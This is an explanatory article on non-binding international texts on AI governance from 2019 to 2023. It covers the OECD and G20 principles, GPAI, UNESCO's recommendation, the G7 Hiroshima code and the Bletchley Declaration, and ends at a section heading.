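# International soft law on frontier AI safety before 2024

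## What soft law is and which texts appeared before 2024

Between May 2019 and December 2023, governments agreed a series of international texts on artificial intelligence (AI). None of them was a treaty, and international lawyers call texts of this sort soft law. The early ones set out principles for AI of every kind, while those of late 2023 dealt with the most capable systems and their particular dangers. The main texts from late 2023 were a set of principles and a code of conduct for developers from the G7, a group of seven rich democracies; the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union (EU) agreed at a summit in England; and a statement on safety testing from a smaller group of governments and companies.

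### Soft law and treaties

Soft law consists of international texts that state expectations or commitments but, unlike treaties, create no legally enforceable duty. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever its title. A declaration can therefore be a treaty if the states that made it meant to bind themselves. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) points out that lawyers presume a significant agreement between states is binding unless the parties indicate otherwise.

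Drafters who want a non-binding text usually make that plain. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, an East–West accord on security and human rights, states that it is not eligible for registration with the UN as a treaty. In 1992 governments put the words "Non-Legally Binding" in the title of their principles on forests. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" in its opening paragraph. The G7 code would fall outside the Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty in any case, because it is addressed to organisations, not states.

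Scholars disagree about what the term "soft law" covers. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, quote the jurist Prosper Weil, for whom non-binding obligations were "simply not law at all". They keep the line between binding and non-binding but find the category of soft law useful because a non-binding promise still creates expectations about how a state will behave. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, prefer a sliding scale. They persuasively explain the disagreement by noting that a judge deciding a case needs to know whether a text binds, while a negotiator drafting one has many ways to make it tighter or looser. All the AI texts of 2023 are non-binding, so distinguishing them requires the sliding scale.

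### Obligation, precision and delegation

Abbott and colleagues built that scale from three properties, each of which can vary without the others.

Obligation is the degree to which a rule is legally binding. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which makes an embassy's archives inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be", is about as strong as international rules get. Recommendations and guidelines are among the weakest, and texts that expressly deny any intent to be bound are weaker still.

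A rule is precise if its wording leaves little room for interpretation. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, unlike "do not drive recklessly." A precise rule is not necessarily stricter than a vague one. Drivers who normally do 50 may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55. Vague standards can work in domestic law because courts decide what they mean case by case. Few international bodies have that power, so vague international rules are mostly interpreted by the people they are supposed to restrain.

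Delegation means giving a third party the authority to interpret the rules, apply them or settle disputes. Members of the World Trade Organization, for example, have given its tribunals the power to rule on trade disputes between them. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost no authority.

Marking obligation, precision and delegation each as high or low gives eight combinations. In 2000, Abbott and colleagues put the G7 as a group, rather than any of its documents, in the lowest row, with spheres of influence and the balance of power. The AI texts of 2023 are all low on obligation, and none is high on precision. The G7 code, for example, asks for action "commensurate to the risks" and leaves the developer to judge what is commensurate. The texts differ more on delegation. Abbott and colleagues rank a forum for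 further negotiation as the weakest form of delegation, and monitoring with publicity some way above it. The governments at Bletchley promised each other little more than a forum, in the shape of future summits. The G7 governments undertook to develop monitoring tools for their code, which is a step towards monitoring with publicity.

### Why governments choose soft law, and what critics say

States routinely negotiate a final bargain, sign it and then declare it unenforceable. Two large companies would seldom do this, and Guzman and Meyer treat the states' practice as a puzzle to be explained.

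Governments use soft law partly because it is quicker and easier to agree on than a treaty. A treaty normally needs domestic approval after signature, which in the United States can mean a Senate vote, and governments bargain harder over words that will bind them. The Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, set up a committee in September 2019 to examine a legal framework for AI (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law*). The resulting convention opened for signature in September 2024. By contrast, the G7 began its talks on advanced AI in May 2023 and finished a code that October.

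Soft law also lets countries with very different laws and interests accept a common statement, because each stays free to carry it out in its own way. The governments at Bletchley, for example, stated in their declaration that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and legal frameworks.

Guzman and Meyer argue that states also prefer soft law when they doubt that today's rule will still be a good one tomorrow. Because the penalty for departing from a soft rule is small, a state that thinks the rule is outdated can abandon it and press others to follow, without reopening the negotiation. The drawback is that the small penalty also tempts states to depart from a rule merely to gain an advantage over those who keep to it. The argument about uncertainty fits AI in 2023 well. The G7 leaders described their code as a "living document" and as something for developers to follow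 while governments worked out more lasting rules. Whether the drawback applies equally to AI depends on how much a developer gains by cutting corners while its rivals do not.

The same paper offers a further explanation, that punishing a breach can leave the parties worse off overall. When a state breaks a treaty, its reputation suffers without any gain to its partners, and retaliation hurts both sides. Harder law deters more breaches but makes each remaining breach more harmful to everyone. If the parties expect breaches anyway, a weaker promise may leave them better off together.

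Soft law also lets companies and campaign groups take part directly, whereas only states and international organisations make treaties. Involving companies was almost necessary for the most capable AI. The UK government's October 2023 background paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, predicted that such models would come from the few companies with the resources to build them. When governments met at Bletchley to discuss testing those models, ten companies joined them in the resulting statement (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023).

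The standard objection to soft law is that breaching it has no legal consequences. A state injured by a broken treaty can claim reparation and, failing that, take proportionate measures, such as withdrawing a trade concession. Abbott and colleagues write that states can do neither under a non-binding text, though they can complain and apply political pressure. A developer that ignores the G7 code breaks no law unless a national statute requires the same step.

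Defenders of soft law can fairly reply that much binding international law also lacks a court or a police force. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether legal status makes a large practical difference where no third party has real authority. They note only that states would hardly take such care over wording if they thought legal status made no difference. Guzman and Meyer cite SALT II, the 1979 arms control treaty that the United States declined to ratify but that both it and the Soviet Union kept to for several years. This precedent is of limited help to the AI texts, which have many parties and nothing as easy to count as the launchers that the two SALT II parties could monitor.

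Soft law can lead to binding law. Governments adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a statement of aspiration and later wrote binding covenants on the same subject. But Shaffer and Pollack warn against assuming that soft law always does this, since governments sometimes promote a soft text to weaken binding rules they dislike.

The distinction between compliance and effectiveness, which Shaffer and Pollack take from the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, matters for judging the 2023 texts. Compliance means that conduct matches a rule, and effectiveness means that the rule changed the conduct. A company that tested its models before 2023 and kept testing them afterwards complies with a rule in favour of testing, though the rule may have had no effect on it.

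### "Frontier AI" and "advanced AI systems"

Two terms recur in these texts. The UK and the Bletchley summit used "frontier AI", and the G7 used "advanced AI systems".

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work and are at least as capable as "today's most advanced models". It also includes narrow systems, built for a single kind of task, whose capabilities could cause harm. A tool for designing proteins could plausibly qualify. The UK's background paper covers only general-purpose models, and adds that in October 2023 these were mainly foundation models made of very large neural networks. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes a foundation model as one trained on massive and varied data so that it succeeds at many tasks.

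The word "today's" makes the definition ambiguous. If it refers to November 2023, then most of the general-purpose models on sale in 2026 count as frontier AI. If it refers to whenever the definition is applied, only the few most advanced models count, and a model drops out of the category as better ones appear, even though it is no less dangerous.

The G7 defines advanced AI systems even more loosely, as "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). The definition sets no threshold for size, computing power or measured ability, so developers must decide for themselves whether it covers them. The two terms overlap heavily, and both cover the largest language models.

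Both came into diplomatic use because the technology changed. Earlier work on AI policy generally started from a system with a known job. In their introduction to AI for the Council of Europe's consultation, Leslie and colleagues use the running example of a team that wants to predict crop yields. The team sets its goal, formulates the problem, and gathers data on soil and weather before training a model. A reviewer can ask who might suffer if the prediction is wrong, so the foreword recommends judging the risks of AI "in context".

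OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in November 2022, and within months general-purpose models were in everyday use. The developer of such a model trains it first, and millions of users and other companies find uses for it afterwards, so there is no single context in which to judge it. A principle such as "be accountable for your system" becomes hard to apply when one company makes the model, another builds a product on it and a third uses that product in a hospital. The governments at Bletchley also said that nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. Older principles still applied, but they gave little guidance on what a developer should do before release. In its *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, the G7 presented its new texts as building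 on the 2019 principles in response to recent developments in advanced AI.

### The bodies and their texts

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also takes part. The group has a rotating presidency and no permanent secretariat. The G20 is a wider forum of large economies that includes China, India and Brazil. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy countries that produces economic research and policy standards. UNESCO is the UN's agency for education, science and culture, and nearly every country is a member. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), launched in 2020, brought governments and experts together on practical projects. The summit series began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government, which chaired that summit, reported that participants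 agreed to hold further summits in South Korea and France.

A UN advisory body found that governments, companies and international organisations had adopted "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" on AI (cited in Natorski, 2025, *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). The table lists only the main texts on civilian AI that governments agreed or issued together.

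| Date | Instrument | Issuer | Participants | Addressee | Follow-up body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | OECD | 42 countries | States and companies | OECD |
| 9 June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | G20 ministers | 19 countries and the EU | States and companies | None of its own |
| 15 June 2020 | Founding statement of GPAI | Founding members | 14 countries and the EU | States | GPAI, with a secretariat at the OECD |
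| 23 November 2021 | Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | UNESCO | 193 countries | Mainly states | UNESCO |
| 30 October 2023 | Guiding principles for developers, and the G7 code | G7 | 7 countries and the EU | Companies and other developers | OECD |
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Summit participants | 28 countries and the EU | Mainly states | Later summits |
| 2 November 2023 | Testing statement | UK, as summit chair | 10 countries, the EU and 10 companies | States and companies | AI safety institutes (government testing bodies) |
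| 2 November 2023 | Statement on a "State of the Science" report | UK, as summit chair | 28 countries and the EU | States | Expert group under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio |
| 26–27 November 2023 | Guidelines for Secure AI System Development | UK and US cybersecurity agencies | Agencies from 18 countries | Companies | None |
| 6 December 2023 | Guiding principles for all AI actors | G7 | 7 countries and the EU | Companies and other AI actors | OECD |

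The texts endorsed by the most countries are addressed mainly to states. Much smaller groups issued the texts on how developers should build and secure their systems. China was in none of those groups, though it took part in the G20, UNESCO and Bletchley texts. Governments kept control even when companies were present. Natorski finds that across AI diplomacy states still set the agenda, negotiate the commitments and decide how to carry them out, and that only a few states take part continuously in the most important collaborations.

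## Earlier principles and partnerships, 2019 to 2022

Before ChatGPT was released, governments had principles from the OECD, a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, and GPAI, a partnership meant to turn principles into projects. The G7 began its talks on advanced AI later, in May 2023.

### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD had studied AI since 2016. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group, and more than 50 people from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. Delegates turned the group's final paper into a draft recommendation in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD's then 36 members and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania signed up, according to AIhub's *Forty-two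 countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

The first half sets out five principles, which apply above all to "AI actors", the people and organisations that play an active part in a system's life from design to retirement. The 2019 version ran, in outline:

1. **Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.** People should steer AI towards benefits such as greater creativity, less inequality and a healthier environment.
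2. **Human-centred values and fairness.** AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and build in safeguards such as a capacity for human decision.
3. **Transparency and explainability.** They should let people know when they are dealing with AI, and give anyone it harms enough information to challenge the outcome.
4. **Robustness, security and safety.** Systems should work properly, and AI actors should manage their risks.
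5. **Accountability.** AI actors should answer for how their systems work and for respecting the other principles.

The second half makes five recommendations to governments: invest in AI research, foster data and computing infrastructure for AI, help trustworthy systems move from the laboratory into use, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally. Much of this is economic policy, such as reviewing AI regulation "to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI".

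An OECD recommendation has no legal force, but the OECD describes it as a political commitment and expects adhering governments to "do their best" to carry it out.

### What the principles said about safety

According to the original wording on safety, reproduced in the OECD's review of the first five years (OECD, 2024), AI systems should be "robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". They should function appropriately in normal use, under foreseeable misuse and in other adverse conditions, without posing "unreasonable safety risk". Under two further clauses, AI actors should keep data, processes and decisions traceable, so that what a system had done could be analysed later, and systematically manage risks such as privacy, digital security, safety and bias in every phase of the system's life.

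The OECD's checklist was sensible for a car's braking system, where engineers already knew roughly what reasonable safety looked like. It was much less helpful to developers of frontier models, because it included no recommendation to check before release whether a model had dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A model with such a capability could be robust in the OECD's sense and still be dangerous because it worked so well.

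The text did not mention model weights either, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The text also did not set any expectation that developers would tell other developers or a government if their models misbehaved.

The clause on systematic risk management could be read generously to cover all of this, but the developer would still have to decide which tests to run, how well to guard the weights and whom to warn. Four of the five principles also included a version of the qualifier "appropriate to the context and consistent with the state of art", which has helped the text stay relevant but leaves AI actors to judge what it requires of them.

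People were already discussing the idea that a model might be too risky to release. In February 2019, as the expert group was finishing its work, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse.

### How the G20 took over the principles

Trade and digital ministers of the G20 (2019) met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June, less than three weeks after the OECD adopted its AI principles. They issued AI principles drawn from the OECD text, and G20 leaders welcomed the principles at the Osaka summit later that month. The G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations to governments, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a text without endorsing it.

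The G20 AI Principles of 2019, drawn from the OECD's, had the support of China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, none of which had signed the OECD text. China and Russia thus endorsed, among other provisions, a call for AI actors to respect democratic values. Their support committed them to little, because the wording was loose and the G20, which has no permanent secretariat, created no body to check what its members did.

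### The 2024 revision and the record of follow-up

The OECD has revised the text twice. In the first revision, on 8 November 2023, a week after the Bletchley summit, its council updated the definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers generative AI. The definition now includes "content" among a system's outputs and allows its objectives to be implicit.

The OECD made the broader revision on 3 May 2024. It added privacy to the heading of the second principle and asked AI actors to address misinformation and unintended uses of AI systems. It also gave more detail on what they should disclose, including a system's capabilities and limitations. The OECD moved the clauses on traceability and risk management to the accountability principle because it had concluded that they applied to all the principles. It also added labour rights and intellectual property to the list of risks.

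The most important addition for frontier AI is a clause saying that, where appropriate, mechanisms should exist to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing "undue harm" or shows "undesired behaviour". The OECD linked this proposal to the 2023 Bletchley summit's discussion of humans losing control of AI, so the summit shaped the revision of the older text. The revised principles do not mention dangerous-capability tests, model weights or the sharing of incidents. The OECD was working on incidents separately, with a monitor that relied on press reports because many incidents never become public.

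By December 2023, the OECD's 38 members and eight other countries adhered to the principles, 46 in all. Saudi Arabia joined them in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025) put the number of non-member adherents at ten, which brings the total to 48.

The OECD follows up by publishing countries' AI policies. It launched an online observatory in February 2020 and twice a year invites officials in some 70 jurisdictions to report their policies to it. By January 2024 the observatory's database held 1,020 initiatives, and 41 adhering countries had a national AI strategy. Only a few countries anywhere had one in 2017.

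The five-year review found evidence in this record of progress on one principle after another. But a count of self-reported policies measures government activity, not whether AI systems became safer or whether governments would have done less without the principles. Some governments told the OECD that they struggled to turn such general principles into practical measures. One said that more work might be needed to assess how well the principles dealt with frontier systems. The review's chart of the main risks that governments saw in generative AI is based on seven replies.

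The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both adopted the OECD's updated definition of an AI system. This is good evidence of the OECD's influence, and it means that wording from a non-binding text now helps determine what binding law covers.

### The Global Partnership on AI

Canada and France wanted a body devoted to AI alone, and in December 2018 they announced plans for an international panel. In June 2020 they launched the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) with twelve other countries and the EU. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists the founders as the G7 countries, Australia, India, Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and the EU.

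A council of member governments took the major decisions at the Global Partnership on AI. Below it, a steering committee of five governments and six non-government members drew up work plans and set up working groups, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. The groups' experts worked on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported them, and a third later opened in Tokyo. The OECD hosted the secretariat under an agreement with Canada and France.

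GPAI produced reports and pilot projects, and left rule-making to others. In 2021 it published recommendations to governments on using AI against climate change. In 2023 members of its social media project argued that a company should not release a generative model to the public without a reliable tool for detecting the model's output.

This work's influence on governments is hard to establish. In their New Delhi declaration of December 2023, GPAI ministers acknowledged the partnership's "contribution" to the G7's statement on the Hiroshima Process and to the Bletchley Declaration, but the acknowledgment does not specify what GPAI contributed, and the ministers were assessing their own partnership.

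Critics of GPAI focused on its design and backing. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* argues that Canada and France had envisioned an independent institution under their own leadership, and accepted the OECD as host for legal and administrative convenience. The Montreal and Paris centres therefore oversaw the working groups, while the secretariat worked from the OECD. The OECD also ran its own network of AI experts, which had more than 400 members by 2024. Science|Business' *Two global AI initiatives merge, aim to involve more developing countries* (2024) adds that GPAI had weak support from the United States and little involvement from China, the two main sources of AI technology.

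Money and hosting became urgent issues in 2023 because the agreement on GPAI's secretariat was due to end that December. Talks on a replacement failed that year, according to the concept note that GPAI (2024) approved the following June, and members extended the old arrangement by six months. At the New Delhi meeting that December, 29 members nonetheless adopted the declaration unanimously, as *Global Partnership on AI member nations unanimously adopt New Delhi declaration* (Outlook Business, 2023) reported, and promised in it to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity".

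A working group of 18 members then presented the options of keeping the existing structure with a secretariat outside the OECD or combining with the OECD under the GPAI name. In March 2024 GPAI's executive council chose to combine. On 3–4 July, ministers announced the "integrated partnership" in the GPAI (2024) declaration, again issued from New Delhi.

Under the new arrangement, all members have an equal say, whether or not they belong to the OECD. Members that do not pay into the OECD's core budget owe 20,000 euros a year, compared with the old secretariat contribution of 54,000 euros. Canada, France and Japan continue to fund their own centres. Any existing member can block a new one because admission requires consensus.

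The partnership began with 44 countries: the OECD's members plus Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Science|Business judged that the change made GPAI "just another programme at the OECD", though one in which outsiders could influence policy. The terms support this view, since the partnership operates under the OECD's rules of procedure, and GPAI experts who want to run a project outside the agreed programme must find their own funding and use a separate brand. By February 2026, GPAI ministers were discussing projects that ranged from AI in agriculture to the reporting framework for the G7 code (GPAI, 2026).

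### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It is much longer than the OECD text, with four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including gender, culture, education and the environment. It is also firmer in places: it rules out using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and says people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

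Almost every country belonged to UNESCO, but the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, had left at the end of 2018 and so had no vote on the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It rejoined in July 2023, then announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of 2026.

UNESCO published two tools in 2023 to help put the Recommendation into practice. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a country's laws, institutions, skills, research and infrastructure. Dozens of governments have taken part, including many with little AI industry. In the Ethical Impact Assessment, a public body that plans to buy an AI system works through questions about whom the system might affect and whether its design respects UNESCO's principles.

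Neither tool is much use for a frontier model. The readiness assessment measures how well a government has prepared, and the impact assessment works best for a system with a known purpose. The Recommendation's brief passage on safety and security calls on AI actors to prevent harms and vulnerabilities to attack throughout a system's life, and suggests better access to good training data as a way to do this. It does not discuss dangerous capabilities or the theft of a model.

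UNESCO nevertheless saw the Recommendation as a way to address the new systems. In March 2023, after more than a thousand people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, UNESCO urged governments to implement the Recommendation without delay.

### What the negotiators of 2023 inherited

UNESCO's Recommendation had the widest reach. At the end of 2023 it covered more than four times as many countries as the OECD principles, and GPAI had 29 members. The OECD had the steadiest follow-up, with permanent staff, a policy database and a duty to report to its council. UNESCO's assessments can examine a single country in more depth, but they depend on governments volunteering for them. GPAI ran expert projects, but its secretariat had no settled home by late 2023.

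None of the three was precise about what a developer should do. UNESCO came closest to definite rules with its limits on surveillance and social scoring, but these concern how people use AI. The OECD was most exact in its definitions. Its principles and UNESCO's were compatible enough for GPAI ministers to reaffirm both in one sentence in July 2024.

Negotiators in 2023 could use terms the OECD had already defined, such as "AI actors" and "lifecycle", to divide responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a system without first agreeing on what to call them. When the G7 extended its guiding principles beyond developers in December 2023, it addressed them to "all AI actors". The OECD could also supply staff to the G7, which has none of its own.

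Membership was a harder problem. The OECD and GPAI had people working on AI but did not include China. UNESCO included China but, until July 2023, not the United States. Both countries belonged to the G20, but it had no permanent staff to do the work. Few poorer countries took part in the detailed work. None of the 42 governments that signed the OECD principles in 2019 was African, and by the end of 2023 Egypt was the only African country to have joined them. Anyone who wanted a technical discussion of frontier AI therefore had to choose between a small group that could agree quickly and a new forum that included China. Japan worked through the G7 in May 2023, and the United Kingdom included China in a new summit at Bletchley that November.

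## How the G7 negotiated the Hiroshima texts

Japan, which held the G7 presidency in 2023, had wanted international guidelines on AI for years. Its communications minister proposed guidelines for AI developers to G7 colleagues as early as 2016, according to *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (上河辺, 2023), a report from the Japanese digital-policy institute JIPDEC. ChatGPT made the subject urgent for the other members too. Between April and December 2023, the G7 moved from a few lines in a ministerial declaration to a finished package of principles, a code of conduct and joint projects.

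### Takasaki and Hiroshima

The G7's digital and technology ministers met in Takasaki, Japan, on 29 and 30 April. Digital Watch's *G7 digital and tech ministers discuss AI, data flows, digital infrastructure, standards* records that India, Indonesia and Ukraine attended as guests, along with the OECD, the UN and the World Bank. AI was only one of six themes, but the discussions kept returning to ChatGPT. One participant described them to Asia News Network (2023) as "very intense".

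The ministers favoured "risk-based" regulation, in which rules become stricter as the potential harm grows (*G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say*, Reuters report in The Jakarta Post, 2023). They adopted an action plan to make countries' AI standards and assessment tools compatible. They also planned further G7 talks on generative AI, covering governance, copyright, transparency and disinformation, and wanted the OECD and GPAI to help.

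Leaders met in Hiroshima three weeks later. In their communiqué of 20 May, which RTÉ quoted, they told ministers to set up "the Hiroshima AI process, through a G7 working group" and to discuss generative AI by the end of the year. The suggested topics were nearly the same as at Takasaki and included neither a code of conduct nor tests for dangerous capabilities.

Japan set up the working group on 30 May from the officials who had prepared the AI part of the Takasaki meeting, so its members already knew one another and the subject. They met on 31 May and 5 July.

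### The transatlantic proposal for a code

On the day of the working group's first meeting, the European Union and the United States proposed a code of conduct in another forum, the EU–US Trade and Technology Council, which they had created in 2021 to coordinate their policies. In December 2022 the council issued a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI, under which experts would agree on common terms, cooperate on technical standards and develop ways to measure and monitor risks. The OECD took its definitions of "algorithm" and "machine learning" in *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024) from the council's 2023 list of terms.

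The council's ministers met in Luleå, Sweden, at the end of May 2023. Margrethe Vestager, an executive vice-president of the European Commission, and Antony Blinken, the US secretary of state, announced there that the two sides would draft a voluntary code for AI companies. Vestager argued that the EU's AI Act, then still a bill, would not take effect for years and that companies needed something to follow in the meantime.

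The EU and the United States did not issue a separate transatlantic code. They had said in Luleå that their work on generative AI would complement the Hiroshima Process, and Japan's communications ministry held talks with Vestager around the time of the working group's July meeting. By September the G7 ministers had committed to a code for developers, though the leaders had not requested one in May.

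The timing strongly suggests that the idea of a code came to the G7 from the Luleå meeting. Particular clauses are much harder to trace to the council, because the first official outline of the code's contents came from the G7 ministers. But the code does keep Vestager's rationale of providing a stopgap while governments work on lasting rules.

### What G7 governments told the OECD

Japan sent the other members a questionnaire in June and asked the OECD to analyse the answers. The OECD wrote its report, *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, in July and August. The first chapter traces the growth of generative AI using the OECD's own data, and the second presents the answers.

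All the respondents named disinformation, and the resulting manipulation of opinion, as a risk of generative AI. Most also named infringement of intellectual property and threats to privacy. Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, ranked disinformation, copyright and privacy in the same order before a parliamentary committee, then added bias and discrimination (the transcript is on openparliament.ca). All the respondents also named three opportunities: higher productivity, more innovation and entrepreneurship, and help in solving global problems. They also mentioned health care and the climate.

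Even with the EU included, "all" means at most eight replies. The OECD called the results a snapshot of the first half of 2023. The questionnaire recorded which risks governments were worried about and did not estimate how likely or severe each one was.

### The ministers' draft of 7 September

The ministers next met online on 7 September, with the OECD and GPAI taking part. The meeting lasted one hour, according to *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023), a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office. An hour is hardly long enough to negotiate a text, so officials had presumably settled the wording beforehand.

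The ministers endorsed the OECD's report and then divided the remaining work by urgency. They would first send the leaders principles and a code for developers, because they considered a developers' code "one of the most urgent priorities for global society". Principles for everyone else who deploys or uses advanced AI could wait until the end of the year.

The G7 (2023) ministers' statement includes a list of ten possible principles for developers. They would:

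1. take safety measures and consider risks to society before deployment;
2. look for vulnerabilities afterwards and reduce them;
3. publish what their models can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
4. share information with one another, governments, civil society and academia;
5. develop and disclose plans for managing risk;
6. invest in security, including against insiders;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks;
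8. give priority to research on reducing risks;
9. give priority to systems that address problems such as climate change and disease;
10. support international technical standards.

The replies to the questionnaire clearly influenced this draft. Watermarks are a response to disinformation, the one risk every respondent had named, and the ministers also planned joint research on detecting AI-generated falsehoods. Copyright and personal data had no separate principle in September, though the ministers promised to keep considering them. The final text has an eleventh principle, which covers these two subjects.

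However, the questionnaire does not explain the parts of the code that matter most for frontier AI. The governments worried mainly about what chatbots produce and the data that goes into them. Under the finished code, developers should also check whether a model could copy itself, carry out cyberattacks or help someone build a biological weapon. These checks closely match commitments that the White House had obtained from leading AI companies in July 2023, which the US government had presented as a contribution to the Hiroshima Process. Washington most likely brought them into the negotiation.

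### Consultation and the texts of 30 October

Industry was involved from the beginning. Four days before the Takasaki meeting, the Tech7, a group of technology trade associations from G7 countries, issued recommendations for the ministers through its European member, DIGITALEUROPE (2023). Companies probably had more influence indirectly, because several of the draft principles repeated commitments the largest developers had already made to the White House. Civil society groups had no comparable means of influencing the texts.

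Public consultation came late. Japan planned to gather views from outside the G7 at the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to governments, companies and campaigners, which it hosted in Kyoto in October. That month the European Commission invited comments on the draft principles, and EU Reporter's *Commission gathers views on G7 Guiding Principles on generative Artificial Intelligence* noted that the G7 would base its code on these principles. The draft already contained eleven principles, so the G7 had added the one on data and copyright before the Commission asked the public. Comments may have changed some of the wording, but the final texts were due on 30 October, which left little time to change the structure.

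Experts from GPAI, one of the G7's partners, wanted a reliable detector to be a condition of releasing a model. The G7 adopted a weaker version in the code, asking for ways to authenticate content only "where appropriate and technically feasible".

On 30 October the leaders welcomed the guiding principles and the code, and called on developers to commit to applying the code. In their *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023), they also told ministers to complete a wider policy framework by the end of the year and to consult governments, academics, companies and civil society, including in developing countries. They ordered this broader consultation on the day they published the code, which they promised to review and update.

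Some companies responded quickly. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, declared its support in November and said the code would inform its practices. The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, published recommendations for the process in *Generative AI* (2023) on 30 November, a month after the code was finished and a day before ministers approved the rest of the package.

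### The Comprehensive Policy Framework

The ministers agreed the Hiroshima AI Process Comprehensive Policy Framework on 1 December, and the leaders endorsed it on 6 December. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, list its four parts:

1. the OECD's report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI;
2. the guiding principles, in one version for developers and another for all AI actors;
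3. the code of conduct for developers;
4. joint projects.

The principles for all AI actors were the only new text. They extend the eleven developer principles to those who deploy and use advanced AI, as far as each applies, and add a twelfth on responsible use. For example, a hospital that buys a chatbot can hardly secure the model's weights, but it can train its staff and report problems.

The code expands on the developer principles, and the OECD's report gives a common account of the problem. The joint projects were to involve the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO. The ministers had already announced one of these in September, a "Global Challenge" on trust in the age of generative AI. They also drew up the work plan the leaders had requested, so that the process could continue when the presidency passed to Italy in 2024.

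The G7 finished the framework in December. Some accounts date the whole framework to 30 October, including one passage in *Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) by CAIDP, a civil society group that works on AI policy. But the leaders gave instructions that day to finish it by the end of the year, and CAIDP's own timeline gives the December date.

### How one text suited different legal systems

The G7 members disagreed about whether AI needed its own statute. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021 and Canada had introduced a bill in 2022, both covering many industries. Habuka and Socol de la Osa write that Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States leaned instead towards rules for particular industries or for the most powerful models. In 2023 these three relied mainly on guidance and voluntary commitments. The EU itself was divided, as France, Germany and Italy argued that November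 for leaving foundation models to codes of conduct.

Ministers had prepared for this disagreement from the start. At Takasaki they acknowledged that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members", as quoted in Daily Excelsior's *G7 countries advocate for global AI governance*, and the leaders repeated the point at Hiroshima. In September the ministers more explicitly allowed each jurisdiction to apply the principles through laws, voluntary commitments, other instruments or a mixture. The final code, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published in *Documents of Achievement*, has a shorter clause: "Different jurisdictions may take their own unique approaches to implementing these actions".

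This clause let the EU treat its AI Act as one way of carrying out the code, while Japan and the United States could leave the matter to companies. The code also refers to governments developing "more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", and the "and/or" wording meant that none of them had to promise a law. Because the code is addressed to developers, signing it did not oblige a government to change its own plans. The EU continued with the AI Act, and its negotiators reached political agreement on it on 8 December, two days after the G7 leaders endorsed the framework.

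Under the compromise, the G7 agreed on what developers should do but not on what should happen if they failed to do it. A developer that skipped a risk assessment could eventually be fined in France but would face at most criticism in Japan. Habuka and Socol de la Osa nevertheless find the code highly compatible with the members' national rules. This compatibility helps companies that have to satisfy several governments, but it is not very surprising, since the G7 wrote the code in general terms and drew on policies its members already had.

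### Speed and narrow membership

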